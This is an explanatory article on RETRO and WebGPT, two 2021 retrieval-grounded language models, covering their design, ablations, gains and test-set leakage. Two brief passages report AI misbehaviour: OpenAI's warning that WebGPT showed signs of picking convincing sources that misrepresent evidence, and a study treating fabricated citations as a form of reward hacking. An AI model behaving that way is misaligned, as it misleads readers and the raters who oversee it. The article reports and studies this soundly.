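# RETRO and WebGPT: two 2021 designs for grounding language model answers in sources

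## What problems were RETRO and WebGPT built to solve?

RETRO and WebGPT are language-model systems that look up outside text while they write. DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, built RETRO to improve text prediction without ever-larger models. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced the system on 8 December 2021. RETRO searches a fixed database of up to 1.75 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as it predicts text. Nine days later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that searches the live web, quotes pages and writes an answer with references. OpenAI's researchers wanted answers whose accuracy a person could judge.

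### How language models predict text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. At each point in a passage it computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the product of these gives the probability of the whole passage:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token. To generate text, the system picks a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, and the largest RETRO model has 7.5 billion. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts a huge body of general text well. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training on a narrower task such as answering questions.

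Both systems use transformers, a type of neural network built on an operation called attention. An attention layer updates the internal representation of each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, using weights it computes anew from each text. In cross-attention, the information comes from a second text, such as a passage found by a search.

Researchers score a model by how much probability it gave to the actual next tokens in text it had not trained on. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 16 corresponds to a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. Models cut text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexities hard to compare. If two models each assign a 1,000-byte passage a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, each needs 800 bits to encode it, and they have predicted it equally well. But a model that cuts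 the passage into 200 tokens averages 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 16, while one that cuts it into 250 tokens averages 3.2 bits and has a perplexity of about 9. Bits per byte, the total number of bits divided by the length in bytes, is 0.8 for both, which is why Borgeaud and colleagues preferred it. Lower is better on both measures.

Searching a large collection by meaning requires embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored embeddings closest to the query's. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about who the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is. A passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers it, but a keyword search would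 have trouble finding that passage because it doesn't contain the words "bad guy". The embeddings of the two phrases can still be close together.

### What goes wrong when a model relies on its weights

Pretraining leaves a good deal of factual knowledge in a model's weights, which serve as its parametric memory. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) listed the drawbacks of relying on this memory alone: developers cannot easily revise or extend it, it offers little insight into where a prediction came from, and the model may produce "hallucinations", plausible statements that are false.

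Some of a model's false statements repeat what people have written. In a test by Nakano and colleagues, GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which is a reasonable prediction of what appears on the internet. They called such errors imitative falsehoods. Most hallucinations are different, because a model can produce them even if nobody has written them before. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

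Their explanation starts from a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half errors, and label as valid whatever the language model assigns a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that the rate at which a model generates errors is tied to the rate at which this classifier mislabels statements:

generation error ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

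V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The correction terms are small for birthdays, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one and pretraining tends to produce good calibration. A model writes fluently and rarely makes spelling or grammar mistakes because spelling and grammar follow patterns it can learn from countless examples, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

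Later training could still teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models for the fact that they guess instead. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains. Their analysis also covers models with a search tool. Retrieval helps when the search finds the fact, but the model has the same incentive to guess when the search fails. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) still found hallucination in state-of-the-art models.

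A language model's knowledge also goes out of date because its weights don't change after training. It will keep naming a former president as the current one until someone retrains it or gives it newer text. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), storing knowledge implicitly in weights makes it expensive to update and hard to trace to its source.

The missing origin is the fault that matters most for checking answers. A model's weights don't record which document it learned something from, and without search it produces references the same way it produces any other text. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% depending on the model, and was 35.3% among the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it answered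 only about half the time. Asking for sources can make fabrication more common. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared prompts with and without a request for citations on twelve open-weight models. The request sharply raised fabrication in models trained further after pretraining, but did not raise it in purely pretrained models; the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

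### Grounding, verifiability and truth

Grounding means making a model's output depend on, and agree with, identifiable external text. Verifiability is how easily a reader can check a claim in an answer against the source offered for it. An answer may be well grounded but still hard to verify if the reader never sees the retrieved text that shaped it.

Neither property is the same as truth. A source supports a claim when its text gives adequate grounds for it, but the source itself may be wrong. Nakano and colleagues reported such a failure in their own system, WebGPT. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They attributed such failures to quotations from unreliable sources. A reader who checked only whether a reference supported the sentence could have accepted this answer.

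A system can also answer correctly without retrieving the answer. Lewis and colleagues found that theirs correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages and others from parametric memory. In both cases, a reader might have been unable to confirm the correct answer from the passages.

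### Earlier retrieval systems

By 2021 several groups had connected transformers to text databases, usually English Wikipedia, and both papers build on or react to their work.

The kNN-LM of Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, keeps one database entry for every token of a text collection: an embedding of the words before the token, and the token itself. At each step the system finds the stored contexts nearest to the current one, turns the tokens that followed them into a probability distribution, and blends this with the model's own prediction:

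p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_LM

Developers tune the weight λ. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a database of about 3 billion to search, reached a perplexity of 13.73, better than the 15.17 of the same design trained on all 3 billion. Retrieval may not account for all of kNN-LM's gains, though. In experiments where the database held only the model's own training text, *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the improvement without retrieval, by combining two of the model's internal representations.

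Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), from Karpukhin and colleagues, is a search component for question answering. One network embeds questions and another embeds passages, and training moves each question's embedding closer to that of a passage that answers it and further from those of other passages. A separate reader model then extracts the answer from the retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR's top 20 passages contained an answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for a standard keyword method.

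*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) moved retrieval into pretraining. The model fills in missing words using retrieved documents, and a document that makes the right word more probable gets a higher relevance score. The retriever therefore learns from plain text, without anyone labeling which documents are relevant. But the retriever's embeddings change as it learns, so the system has to re-embed the whole collection every several hundred training steps.

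Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), from Lewis and colleagues, combined DPR with a model that writes free-form answers, and fine-tuned the two together. It was also an early demonstration that changing a database can keep a model current without retraining. The team took 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and gave the same model a copy of Wikipedia from each date. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the matching copy, but only 12% and 4% with the wrong one.

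*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which processes each retrieved passage separately and combines them only while generating the answer. Processing time therefore grows in proportion to the number of passages, and the system can use a hundred at once. A 770-million-parameter FiD model with access to Wikipedia scored 44.1% on Natural Questions, while an 11-billion-parameter model that answered from its weights scored 36.6%.

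Borgeaud and colleagues compared RETRO with these systems along the following lines:

| System | Database size, order of magnitude | One search for each | Use of the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | 10⁹ tokens | token | Blended into next-token probabilities |
| DPR | 10⁹ tokens | prompt | A reader extracts the answer |
| REALM | 10⁹ tokens | prompt | Placed before the prompt |
| RAG | 10⁹ tokens | prompt | Cross-attention |
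| FiD | 10⁹ tokens | prompt | Cross-attention |
| RETRO | 10¹² tokens | chunk of 64 tokens | Chunked cross-attention |

The thousandfold increase in database size depends on the unit of retrieval, shown in the third column. Borgeaud and colleagues put the kNN-LM embeddings for 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia at 15 terabytes, so storing an entry for every token is impractical for trillions of tokens. Searching once per prompt takes little compute and suits a short question, but a long text moves on to subjects that its opening didn't suggest. RETRO searches once per chunk, which keeps the database manageable and still lets the model fetch new material as the text continues.

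WebGPT does not fit in the table because it has no database of its own. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that DPR, REALM and RAG all retrieve documents by calculating with embeddings, which lets training adjust the retriever directly. This method makes training fast, but it cannot use an ordinary search engine. BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot from earlier in 2021, had already learned to write its own internet search queries from a collection of human dialogues.

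### What each team set out to do

A larger model predicts text better because it performs more computation on every token and has more room to memorise its training text. These normally increase together, but Borgeaud and colleagues wanted to give a model a very large memory without the computation that the equivalent number of extra parameters would require. FiD's result against a model fourteen times its size had already suggested that this could work for short factual questions, and RETRO was meant to do it for text of any kind. As side benefits, the team expected that people could inspect the retrieved passages and that operators could update the model by changing its database. In the summary that DeepMind published with the paper, Borgeaud and colleagues presented retrieval as an alternative to adding ever more parameters, with the rising energy use that involves. The natural test of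 RETRO is therefore how well it predicts text for its size.

Nakano and colleagues started from long-form question answering, where a system writes about a paragraph to answer an open-ended question. They used Microsoft's Bing for retrieval instead of trying to improve on it, because it was already powerful and indexed many recent pages. GPT-3 could already write, so they trained it to search, read and quote, which people do well and a model can learn to copy.

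OpenAI used human judgements to train and evaluate WebGPT. Without references, a person rating an answer about an unfamiliar subject would have to research it independently, which is slow and subjective. With quoted extracts beside the answer, raters can check whether the extracts support it, and they agree with each other more often. The references primarily served these raters, though ordinary readers can follow them up too. OpenAI warned that references would not always be enough, because a sufficiently capable model would pick sources that people find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence. It already saw signs of this in WebGPT.

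## How does RETRO look up text and use it to predict what comes next?

RETRO works through text in chunks of 64 tokens. At the end of each chunk, it searches its database for similar passages and uses them to predict the next 64 tokens. Much of the design is meant to keep the search practical over trillions of tokens and to prevent retrieved passages from revealing the text the model has to predict.

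In an example from Borgeaud and colleagues, RETRO predicted the text of Wikipedia's article on *Great Circle*, a 2021 novel by Maggie Shipstead. For the third chunk, which is about the book's reviews and sales, RETRO retrieved passages that mentioned the magazine *Publishers Weekly* and described the reception of other books. The fourth chunk names the same magazine, and RETRO predicted that name much better with the passages than without them. Wikipedia's editors added or heavily revised the article after the team collected its data, so RETRO was not simply finding a stored copy.

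### The database and the search

Each database entry has a value and a key. The value is a pair [N, F], where N is a chunk of 64 tokens and F is its continuation, the 64 tokens that follow it in the same document. The key is an embedding of N alone. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes a vector for each token in N, and the key is the average of those vectors.

The chunks don't overlap, so most of them appear twice, once as the neighbor chunk (N) in their own entry and once as the continuation (F) in the entry before. With one key per 64 tokens, the full database has 28 billion keys. Its text comes from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia articles and computer code, which also supplies the training text. RETRO searches 600 billion tokens of this text during training and the full 1.75 trillion during evaluation.

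To find the neighbours of a chunk C, the system computes BERT(C) and looks for the keys at the smallest squared L2 distance:

d(C, N) = ‖BERT(C) − BERT(N)‖²

In other words, it subtracts one embedding from the other, squares each of the differences and adds them up. Comparing C with all 28 billion keys would take too long. ScaNN, a search library from Google, finds approximately the nearest ones in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, about 10 milliseconds for the full database. The result is a set of k neighbours, each with its continuation:

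Ret(C) = ([N¹, F¹], …, [Nᵏ, Fᵏ])

To check the search, Borgeaud and colleagues restricted it to Wikipedia and counted how many links separated each chunk's article from its neighbours' articles. These were typically two or three links away, while random pairs of articles are more than five links apart.

Keyword search can find more helpful passages than embedding search. In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) trained a RETRO model of about 630 million parameters and then changed only the way it searched. Its perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with embedding search, and 8.95 with BM25, a standard keyword method that scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Their embeddings came from a model trained specifically to compare sentences, so the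 gap is probably not just due to a weakness of BERT.

BM25 takes a lot of computation on very large collections, a serious drawback for RETRO. As a compromise, the team used BM25 to reorder the 1,000 nearest passages by embedding, but perplexity only came down to 10.46. The embedding search had found only 22% of the passages that BM25 would have ranked in its top four. The team measured only text prediction, so it remains open whether keyword search would help as much with a task like answering questions.

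### Why the search can run before training

BERT's weights are frozen while RETRO trains, so the keys never change. RETRO therefore doesn't have to re-embed its database repeatedly, as REALM does. Doing so would be impractical with billions of keys.

The training text is known in advance, so Borgeaud and colleagues could run the search for every query chunk beforehand and store the neighbours with the training data. Searching during training would have been too slow to keep up with the rest of the computation. NVIDIA's *RETRO Model*, a guide to the company's own version, divides the preparation into three stages: cutting a text collection into a chunk database, building a search index from the BERT embeddings, and finding and saving the neighbours of every chunk in the training samples.

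Because RETRO's embedder is frozen, training cannot improve the search, whereas in REALM it does. RETRO's measure of similarity stays fixed by BERT's own pretraining, and only the part of the system that processes the retrieved text can adapt.

Drawing the training text and the database from the same collection creates another problem. Suppose RETRO is training on a document that is also in the database. The closest match to the document's fifth chunk is that chunk itself, and the continuation stored with it is the sixth chunk, which the model has to predict next. The model would learn little except how to copy the continuation, which would be useless on new text. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore discard any neighbour that comes from the same document as the training text. The filter doesn't catch copies of a passage in other documents, which makes RETRO's gains harder to measure.

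### What each prediction depends on

Take a sequence X of l chunks, C₁ to C_l, with m tokens in each. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the sequence:

L(X | θ, D) = Σᵤ Σᵢ ℓ_θ( xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, Ret(C₁), …, Ret(Cᵤ₋₁) ), where t = (u − 1)m + i

The first sum runs over the chunks, and the second over the m tokens within each chunk, so xₜ is the i-th token of chunk u. D is the database, θ stands for the model's weights, and ℓ_θ is the log-probability the model gives the token. An ordinary language model has the same formula without the Ret terms.

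A model is autoregressive if its prediction for each token depends only on the tokens before it. RETRO remains autoregressive when it uses retrieved text, because the neighbours Ret(C) depend only on C and a fixed database, and the chunks C₁ to Cᵤ₋₁ all come before xₜ. The product of its predictions is therefore still a proper probability for the whole text, and RETRO can still write one token at a time. This also makes its scores directly comparable with those of ordinary models.

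RETRO predicts the first chunk without any neighbours because no chunk comes before it. Borgeaud and colleagues write this condition as Ret(C₁) = ∅, which is confusing because the first chunk does have neighbours, and they help to predict the second chunk. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann, 2025) uses Ret(C₀) = ∅ instead, which matches what the system does.

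### How the encoder prepares the neighbours

RETRO has two networks. The decoder, a transformer language model with some extra layers, makes the predictions. A much smaller encoder converts the retrieved passages into vectors that the extra layers use. The encoder has two layers and about 19 million parameters at every model size. Together, the encoder and the extra layers make the smallest model 30% larger than its counterpart without retrieval, but the largest only 8% larger.

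The encoder processes each neighbour separately. Its self-attention (attention between tokens of the same text) runs in both directions, while the decoder's runs only from each token to those before it. Attending to later tokens is safe in the encoder because a retrieved passage is already complete and RETRO does not have to predict it. For each neighbour, the encoder produces 128 vectors, one for every token of N and F, and each vector can reflect the whole passage.

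The encoding also depends on the chunk that prompted the search. The encoder has its own cross-attention layer, which uses the decoder's activations (its internal vectors) for that chunk. So the same passage about beavers could produce different vectors for a chunk about dams and a chunk about the fur trade.

The two networks therefore have to take turns. In the smallest model, the decoder runs through the self-attention step of its sixth layer, the encoder then processes the neighbours, and the decoder resumes with the result. Before the encoder runs, the decoder has used no retrieved text. The encoding of one chunk's neighbours doesn't depend on the neighbours of any other chunk, so in training the encoder can process the neighbours of all chunks in parallel.

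### Chunked cross-attention

The retrieved text enters the decoder through chunked cross-attention. The smallest model has 12 layers, and layers 6, 9 and 12 include this operation. In its simplest form, the calculation at one position is:

CA(h, Y) = softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

Here h is the decoder's vector at that position, and Y is a matrix with one row for each encoded token of the neighbours. Two neighbours of 128 tokens give it 256 rows. K, Q and V are matrices of weights that training adjusts. The calculation goes as follows:

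1. Qᵀh converts the decoder's vector into a query, and YK converts each retrieved token into a key.
2. Multiplying the keys by the query gives 256 scores, one per retrieved token. A high score means a close match.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. YV converts each retrieved token into a second vector, and the layer averages these vectors using the weights.

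The layer then adds the average to h. It divides one set of weights among the tokens of both neighbours, so it can give nearly all of the weight to a helpful neighbour and almost none to an irrelevant one.

The full version runs several such calculations in parallel and adjusts the scores for relative position, treating each neighbour as if it started at the same place as the chunk that prompted the search. N therefore lines up with that chunk, and F with the chunk that RETRO is about to predict.

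The operation is "chunked" because each position uses the neighbours of only one chunk. A chunk's neighbours first come into use at the chunk's last token, one position before the next chunk begins. A transformer's output at position t is its prediction for token t + 1, so the output at position 64 predicts token 65, the first token of the second chunk. The first chunk is complete by then, so this prediction can use its neighbours. The output at position 63 predicts token 64, which still belongs to the first chunk and helped to determine what the search found. If position 63 had access to the neighbours, information about token 64 would leak into the prediction of that token.

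### One sequence from start to finish

RETRO trains on sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 32 chunks. Each chunk has two neighbours of 128 tokens, so the sequence comes with 32 × 2 × 128 = 8,192 retrieved tokens, four times its own length. Cross-attention distributes them like this:

| Positions | Neighbours used | Tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–63 | None | 2–64 |
| 64–127 | Those of chunk 1 | 65–128 |
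| 128–191 | Those of chunk 2 | 129–192 |
| … | … | … |
| 1,984–2,047 | Those of chunk 31 | 1,985–2,048 |
| 2,048 | Those of chunk 32 | 2,049, if the text continues |

The layer passes the vectors at positions 1 to 63 through unchanged. The neighbours of chunk 32 could only help predict a token beyond the end of the sequence, so only 7,936 of the 8,192 retrieved tokens can affect a training prediction.

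RETRO computes 256 cross-attention scores for each position from 64 onwards, or about 508,000 for the sequence. If every position instead used the neighbours of all the chunks completed so far, the total would be about 8.1 million and would grow with the square of the sequence length.

Neighbours of earlier chunks still influence later predictions, because self-attention carries their information forward. In the smallest model, position 100 receives information from the neighbours of chunk 1 at layer 6. At layer 7, self-attention at position 150 can use the updated vector at position 100. The prediction at position 150 can therefore reflect the neighbours of chunk 1, even though cross-attention at that position covers only the neighbours of chunk 2. By the end of the sequence, a prediction may depend on the neighbours of every earlier chunk.

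When RETRO generates text, it has to look up neighbours as it goes, because the chunks don't exist in advance. It finishes a chunk, embeds it with BERT, searches, encodes the results and writes the next 64 tokens. A prompt shorter than 64 tokens doesn't complete a chunk, so RETRO has nothing to search with. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, solved this in NVIDIA's reproduction of RETRO by adding padding tokens to the left of the prompt so that it ends where the first chunk ends. They also made the interval between searches adjustable. Searching after every token keeps the neighbours relevant to the latest text, which suits short answers, while searching every 64 tokens saves computation on long passages.

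RETRO can also use passages that its own search didn't retrieve. To fine-tune RETRO for question answering, Borgeaud and colleagues replaced the usual neighbours with 20 Wikipedia passages that DPR had retrieved for each question. NVIDIA lets users supply their own passages along with a prompt.

### Which parts of the design matter

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Borgeaud and colleagues ran theirs on a 247-million-parameter model, training each variant on 157 billion tokens instead of the usual 419 billion. They tested the variants on C4, a public collection of web text. The most informative comparison concerned the two halves of a neighbour:

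| Retrieved text | Bits per byte on C4 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.987 |
| Matching chunks (N) only | 0.950 |
| Continuations (F) only | 0.895 |
| Both | 0.822 |

The continuations alone give 56% of the full improvement, and the matching chunks alone give 22%. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann explain that continuations should be useful because a matching chunk resembles the chunk that RETRO has just processed, so its continuation is likely to resemble the chunk that comes next. The continuation may therefore contain the exact words that the model needs. The matching chunk mostly repeats the kind of text that the model has already processed, although it can still supply related names and vocabulary. In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues traced most of RETRO's gain to tokens that also appear in the retrieved text.

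The two shares add up to only 78%, so more than a fifth of the improvement appears only when the model has both halves. This is likely because N indicates how reliable F is. F is probably a good guide to the next chunk if N matches the current one almost word for word, but it is less reliable if N only shares the current chunk's topic. A model with only the continuations can't directly distinguish these cases.

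The other ablations changed the encoder, the number of neighbours in training or the position of the cross-attention layers:

| Variant | Bits per byte on C4 |
|---|---|
| Default design | 0.822 |
| Encoding independent of the chunk that prompted the search | 0.829 |
| No position information in cross-attention | 0.826 |
| Six encoder layers instead of two | 0.821 |
| One neighbour in training instead of two | 0.858 |
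| Four neighbours in training | 0.847 |
| Cross-attention in layer 1 only | 0.827 |
| Cross-attention in layer 6 only | 0.823 |
| Cross-attention in layer 12 only | 0.831 |
| Cross-attention in every layer | 0.860 |
| Cross-attention in every third layer from layer 1 | 0.823 |

A deeper encoder hardly helps. Tripling its depth lowered the score by 0.001 and lengthened training by 20%. *InstructRetro*, a later NVIDIA paper (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2024), also reported no benefit from extra encoder layers.

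Training with one neighbour is clearly worse than training with two. Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that four neighbours brought no substantial improvement for a large amount of extra computation, but in their own figures four did noticeably worse than two, and they didn't explain why. The number of neighbours can change after training, and RETRO models trained with two improved when they had more at evaluation.

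Cross-attention works best away from the two ends of the network. If only layer 12 has it, no self-attention follows to pass the retrieved information on to later positions. If only layer 1 has it, the encoder can use only the decoder's least processed activations. A single cross-attention layer in the middle scores within 0.001 of the default. Putting one in every layer gives the worst score in the table, a surprising result that the team did not explain.

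Differences of a thousandth or two are too small to mean much, since the team reported only one score per variant. At this scale, what the model retrieves matters more than exactly how the decoder incorporates it. Removing the continuations loses more than three-quarters of the improvement over no retrieval, while even the worst variant in the second table loses only about a quarter.

### Adding retrieval to an existing model

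RETRO's decoder is an ordinary transformer apart from its cross-attention layers, so developers can add retrieval to a model they have already trained. Borgeaud and colleagues call this RETROfitting. They inserted chunked cross-attention into every third layer from the sixth onwards, attached an encoder, and gave the new parts random starting weights. Then they froze the original model and trained only the new weights, which make up less than 10% of the total in the 7-billion-parameter model.

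Adding retrieval to already trained models, called RETROfitting, took 6 million sequences, or about 12 billion tokens, which is 3% of the amount used for pretraining. The RETROfitted models soon overtook the originals and came close to RETRO models trained with retrieval from the start.

Freezing the original weights also lets an operator recover the original model exactly by switching retrieval off. When the team trained all the weights instead, performance without retrieval deteriorated, and they concluded that freezing was better. *InstructRetro* reached the opposite conclusion. In a test on an 823-million-parameter model, training all the weights lowered perplexity faster and further than training only the new ones, and the NVIDIA team then used this approach on a 43-billion-parameter model. The two findings are compatible because NVIDIA's test ran for 100 billion tokens, about eight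 times as long as the first team's, and measured how well the model predicted text with retrieval on. Freezing makes most sense for a developer who can do little further training or who needs the original model to stay intact.

RETROfitting also depends on having neighbours that are similar enough to the text. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann RETROfitted a 345-million-parameter model several times, training all the weights, each time with a different cap on how many tokens a neighbour could share with the chunk used to find it. With caps of up to 32 tokens, the model barely learned to use retrieval, and its perplexity never fell below about 10. With higher caps, its perplexity eventually fell to about 5.6, and it reached that level sooner the more overlap they allowed.

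Even then, the model needed about half a million training samples before retrieval began to help, which could be a problem for specialised subjects or languages with little written text. The researchers therefore tried replacing some of the retrieved text with machine-written paraphrases of the input chunk, to guarantee a close match. This cut the training needed by about 40% and left accuracy on Natural Questions about the same, but the best perplexity rose to 6.1.

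## How much did RETRO gain, and how much of the gain was copying?

Retrieval made RETRO a better text predictor at every size DeepMind trained, but later research found that almost all of the improvement came from predicting words that also appear in the retrieved passages. The database may have held a copy of the test text, in which case we learn little about how RETRO would handle new text, or RETRO may have taken a fact or phrase from a different document, which is what retrieval is for. The published experiments only partly separate these cases.

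### Gains in text prediction

Borgeaud and colleagues trained four RETRO models and four ordinary transformers, or baselines, of nearly the same design. Their main test was C4. They also assembled 23 Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily revised in September 2021, after the team had collected its data. The scores are in bits per byte:

| Parameters, baseline / RETRO | C4, baseline | C4, RETRO | New articles, baseline | New articles, RETRO |
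|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132M / 172M | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 368M / 425M | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 1.3B / 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 7.0B / 7.5B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

On C4, the largest RETRO model needed 15% fewer bits than its baseline. The 425-million-parameter RETRO slightly outperformed a baseline sixteen times its size, though the team more cautiously summarised the advantage as "∼10×". The gain fell only from 16% to 15% as the models grew. It could easily have shrunk more, because a bigger model has already memorised more of what a search would find.

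RETRO's extra parameters don't explain the gain on C4. With retrieval switched off, every RETRO model matched its baseline there to two decimal places. LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, is an exception. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, but half of that rise remained with retrieval off. That half must come from the extra parameters or from training with retrieval.

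Retrieval helped least on Curation Corpus, where the model reads an article and predicts its summary. The largest model improved only from 0.52 to 0.50. The article already contains everything in the summary, so the model has little to look up.

### What "25 times fewer parameters" compares

RETRO's best-known result is that it performed comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, with 25 times fewer parameters. The exact ratios are nearer 23 and 24, since RETRO has 7.5 billion parameters, GPT-3 has 175 billion, and Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, has 178 billion. RETRO's count leaves out the tables that turn tokens into vectors, the BERT model that runs the search and, most importantly, the database. The ratio therefore compares the weights of the language models, not the total size or cost of the systems.

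The team also compared RETRO with Gopher, DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model. These are the scores in bits per byte on half of the Pile's 16 tested parts:

| Part of the Pile | Baseline, 7.0B | RETRO, 7.5B | Jurassic-1, 178B | Gopher, 280B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 0.420 | 0.199 | 0.358 | 0.367 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.803 | 0.400 | 0.890 | 0.652 |
| PubMed Central papers | 0.588 | 0.419 | 0.579 | 0.512 |
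| Web pages | 0.771 | 0.626 | 0.669 | 0.688 |
| Philosophy papers | 0.760 | 0.699 | 0.742 | 0.682 |
| US patent backgrounds | 0.603 | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.545 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 1.200 | 1.178 | 0.857 | 1.081 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.177 | 1.164 | 1.037 | 1.135 |

RETRO beat Jurassic-1 on ten of the 16 parts and Gopher on nine. Its baseline, which has no retrieval, beat Jurassic-1 on only two, so retrieval made most of the difference in that comparison. RETRO beat GPT-3 on 13 parts, but the baseline also beat GPT-3 on nine, so much of that advantage must come from other differences, such as the training data.

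RETRO's improvement over the baseline ranges from 53% on GitHub code to 1% on mathematics problems. Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that RETRO did not outperform the baseline on the mathematics problems or the chat logs, although their figures show gains of 1% and 2%. They suspected that the database held little useful text of these kinds or that the search failed to find it. The small gain on mathematics may have a simpler explanation, since a similar problem with different numbers has a different answer. RETRO gained most on code and old books because people republish them word for word.

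### How the gain depends on the size of the database

The team could also shrink the database while leaving the model's weights alone. For the largest model, the scores on C4 were:

| Database size in tokens | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.78 |
| 4 billion | 0.78 |
| 36 billion | 0.77 |
| 90 billion | 0.76 |
| 180 billion | 0.75 |
| 360 billion | 0.74 |
| 900 billion | 0.71 |
| 1.75 trillion | 0.66 |

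A retrieval database of four billion tokens, roughly the size of English Wikipedia, gave no measurable gain. The last doubling of the database, from 900 billion to 1.75 trillion tokens, produced about two-fifths of the total gain.

Leakage could produce a curve like this. If a test passage has exactly one copy in the full database, a random half of the database would contain that copy half of the time, and a random tenth would contain it a tenth of the time. Any gain from such copies would therefore grow in proportion to the size of the database. At the upper end of the table, half of the database gives a little over half of the gain, which is close to this pattern if the smaller databases were random samples.

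But RETRO could produce the same curve without copying, because an obscure fact may also appear in only one document, and RETRO can't use it unless the database includes that document. A tenth of the database gives a quarter of the gain, which suggests that some useful material recurs in many places. That material could be common knowledge and stock phrases, or text with many copies. The curve shows that RETRO's gain on web text depends on a very large database, but it doesn't show whether the useful passages were copies of test text.

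### DeepMind's test for leakage

Some leakage was likely. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that 4.6% of C4's validation examples had a near-duplicate in its training set. RETRO can look up such duplicates during the test, while a baseline can benefit from them only if it memorised them in training.

Borgeaud and colleagues tried to remove duplicates beforehand by deleting any training document whose Jaccard similarity to a test document was 0.8 or more. Here, Jaccard similarity means the number of 13-token sequences that two documents share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together. This method misses a lot of copied text. For example, a web page that reproduces an entire test article and adds the same amount of other text would score only about 0.5 and stay in the database. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built an open database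 of 1.4 trillion tokens for *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* and found that a similarity threshold was not enough to remove near-identical documents. They also had to delete documents that shared a run of 32 tokens with the test text.

Because the filter was imperfect, the DeepMind team also measured the overlap that remained. For each test chunk C, of length m (up to 64 tokens), they found the ten nearest passages in the training data and took the longest run of consecutive tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. If that run has s tokens, the overlap is:

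r(C) = s / m

They then computed bits per byte using only the chunks whose overlap was no more than a threshold α:

bpb(α) = −Σ log₂ p(C) / Σ N(C), summing over chunks with r(C) ≤ α

Here p(C) is the probability the model assigned to the chunk, and N(C) is the chunk's length in bytes. At α = 100%, this is the ordinary score. At α = 12.5%, the lowest threshold in the paper, it covers only chunks whose longest shared run is at most 8 of their 64 tokens.

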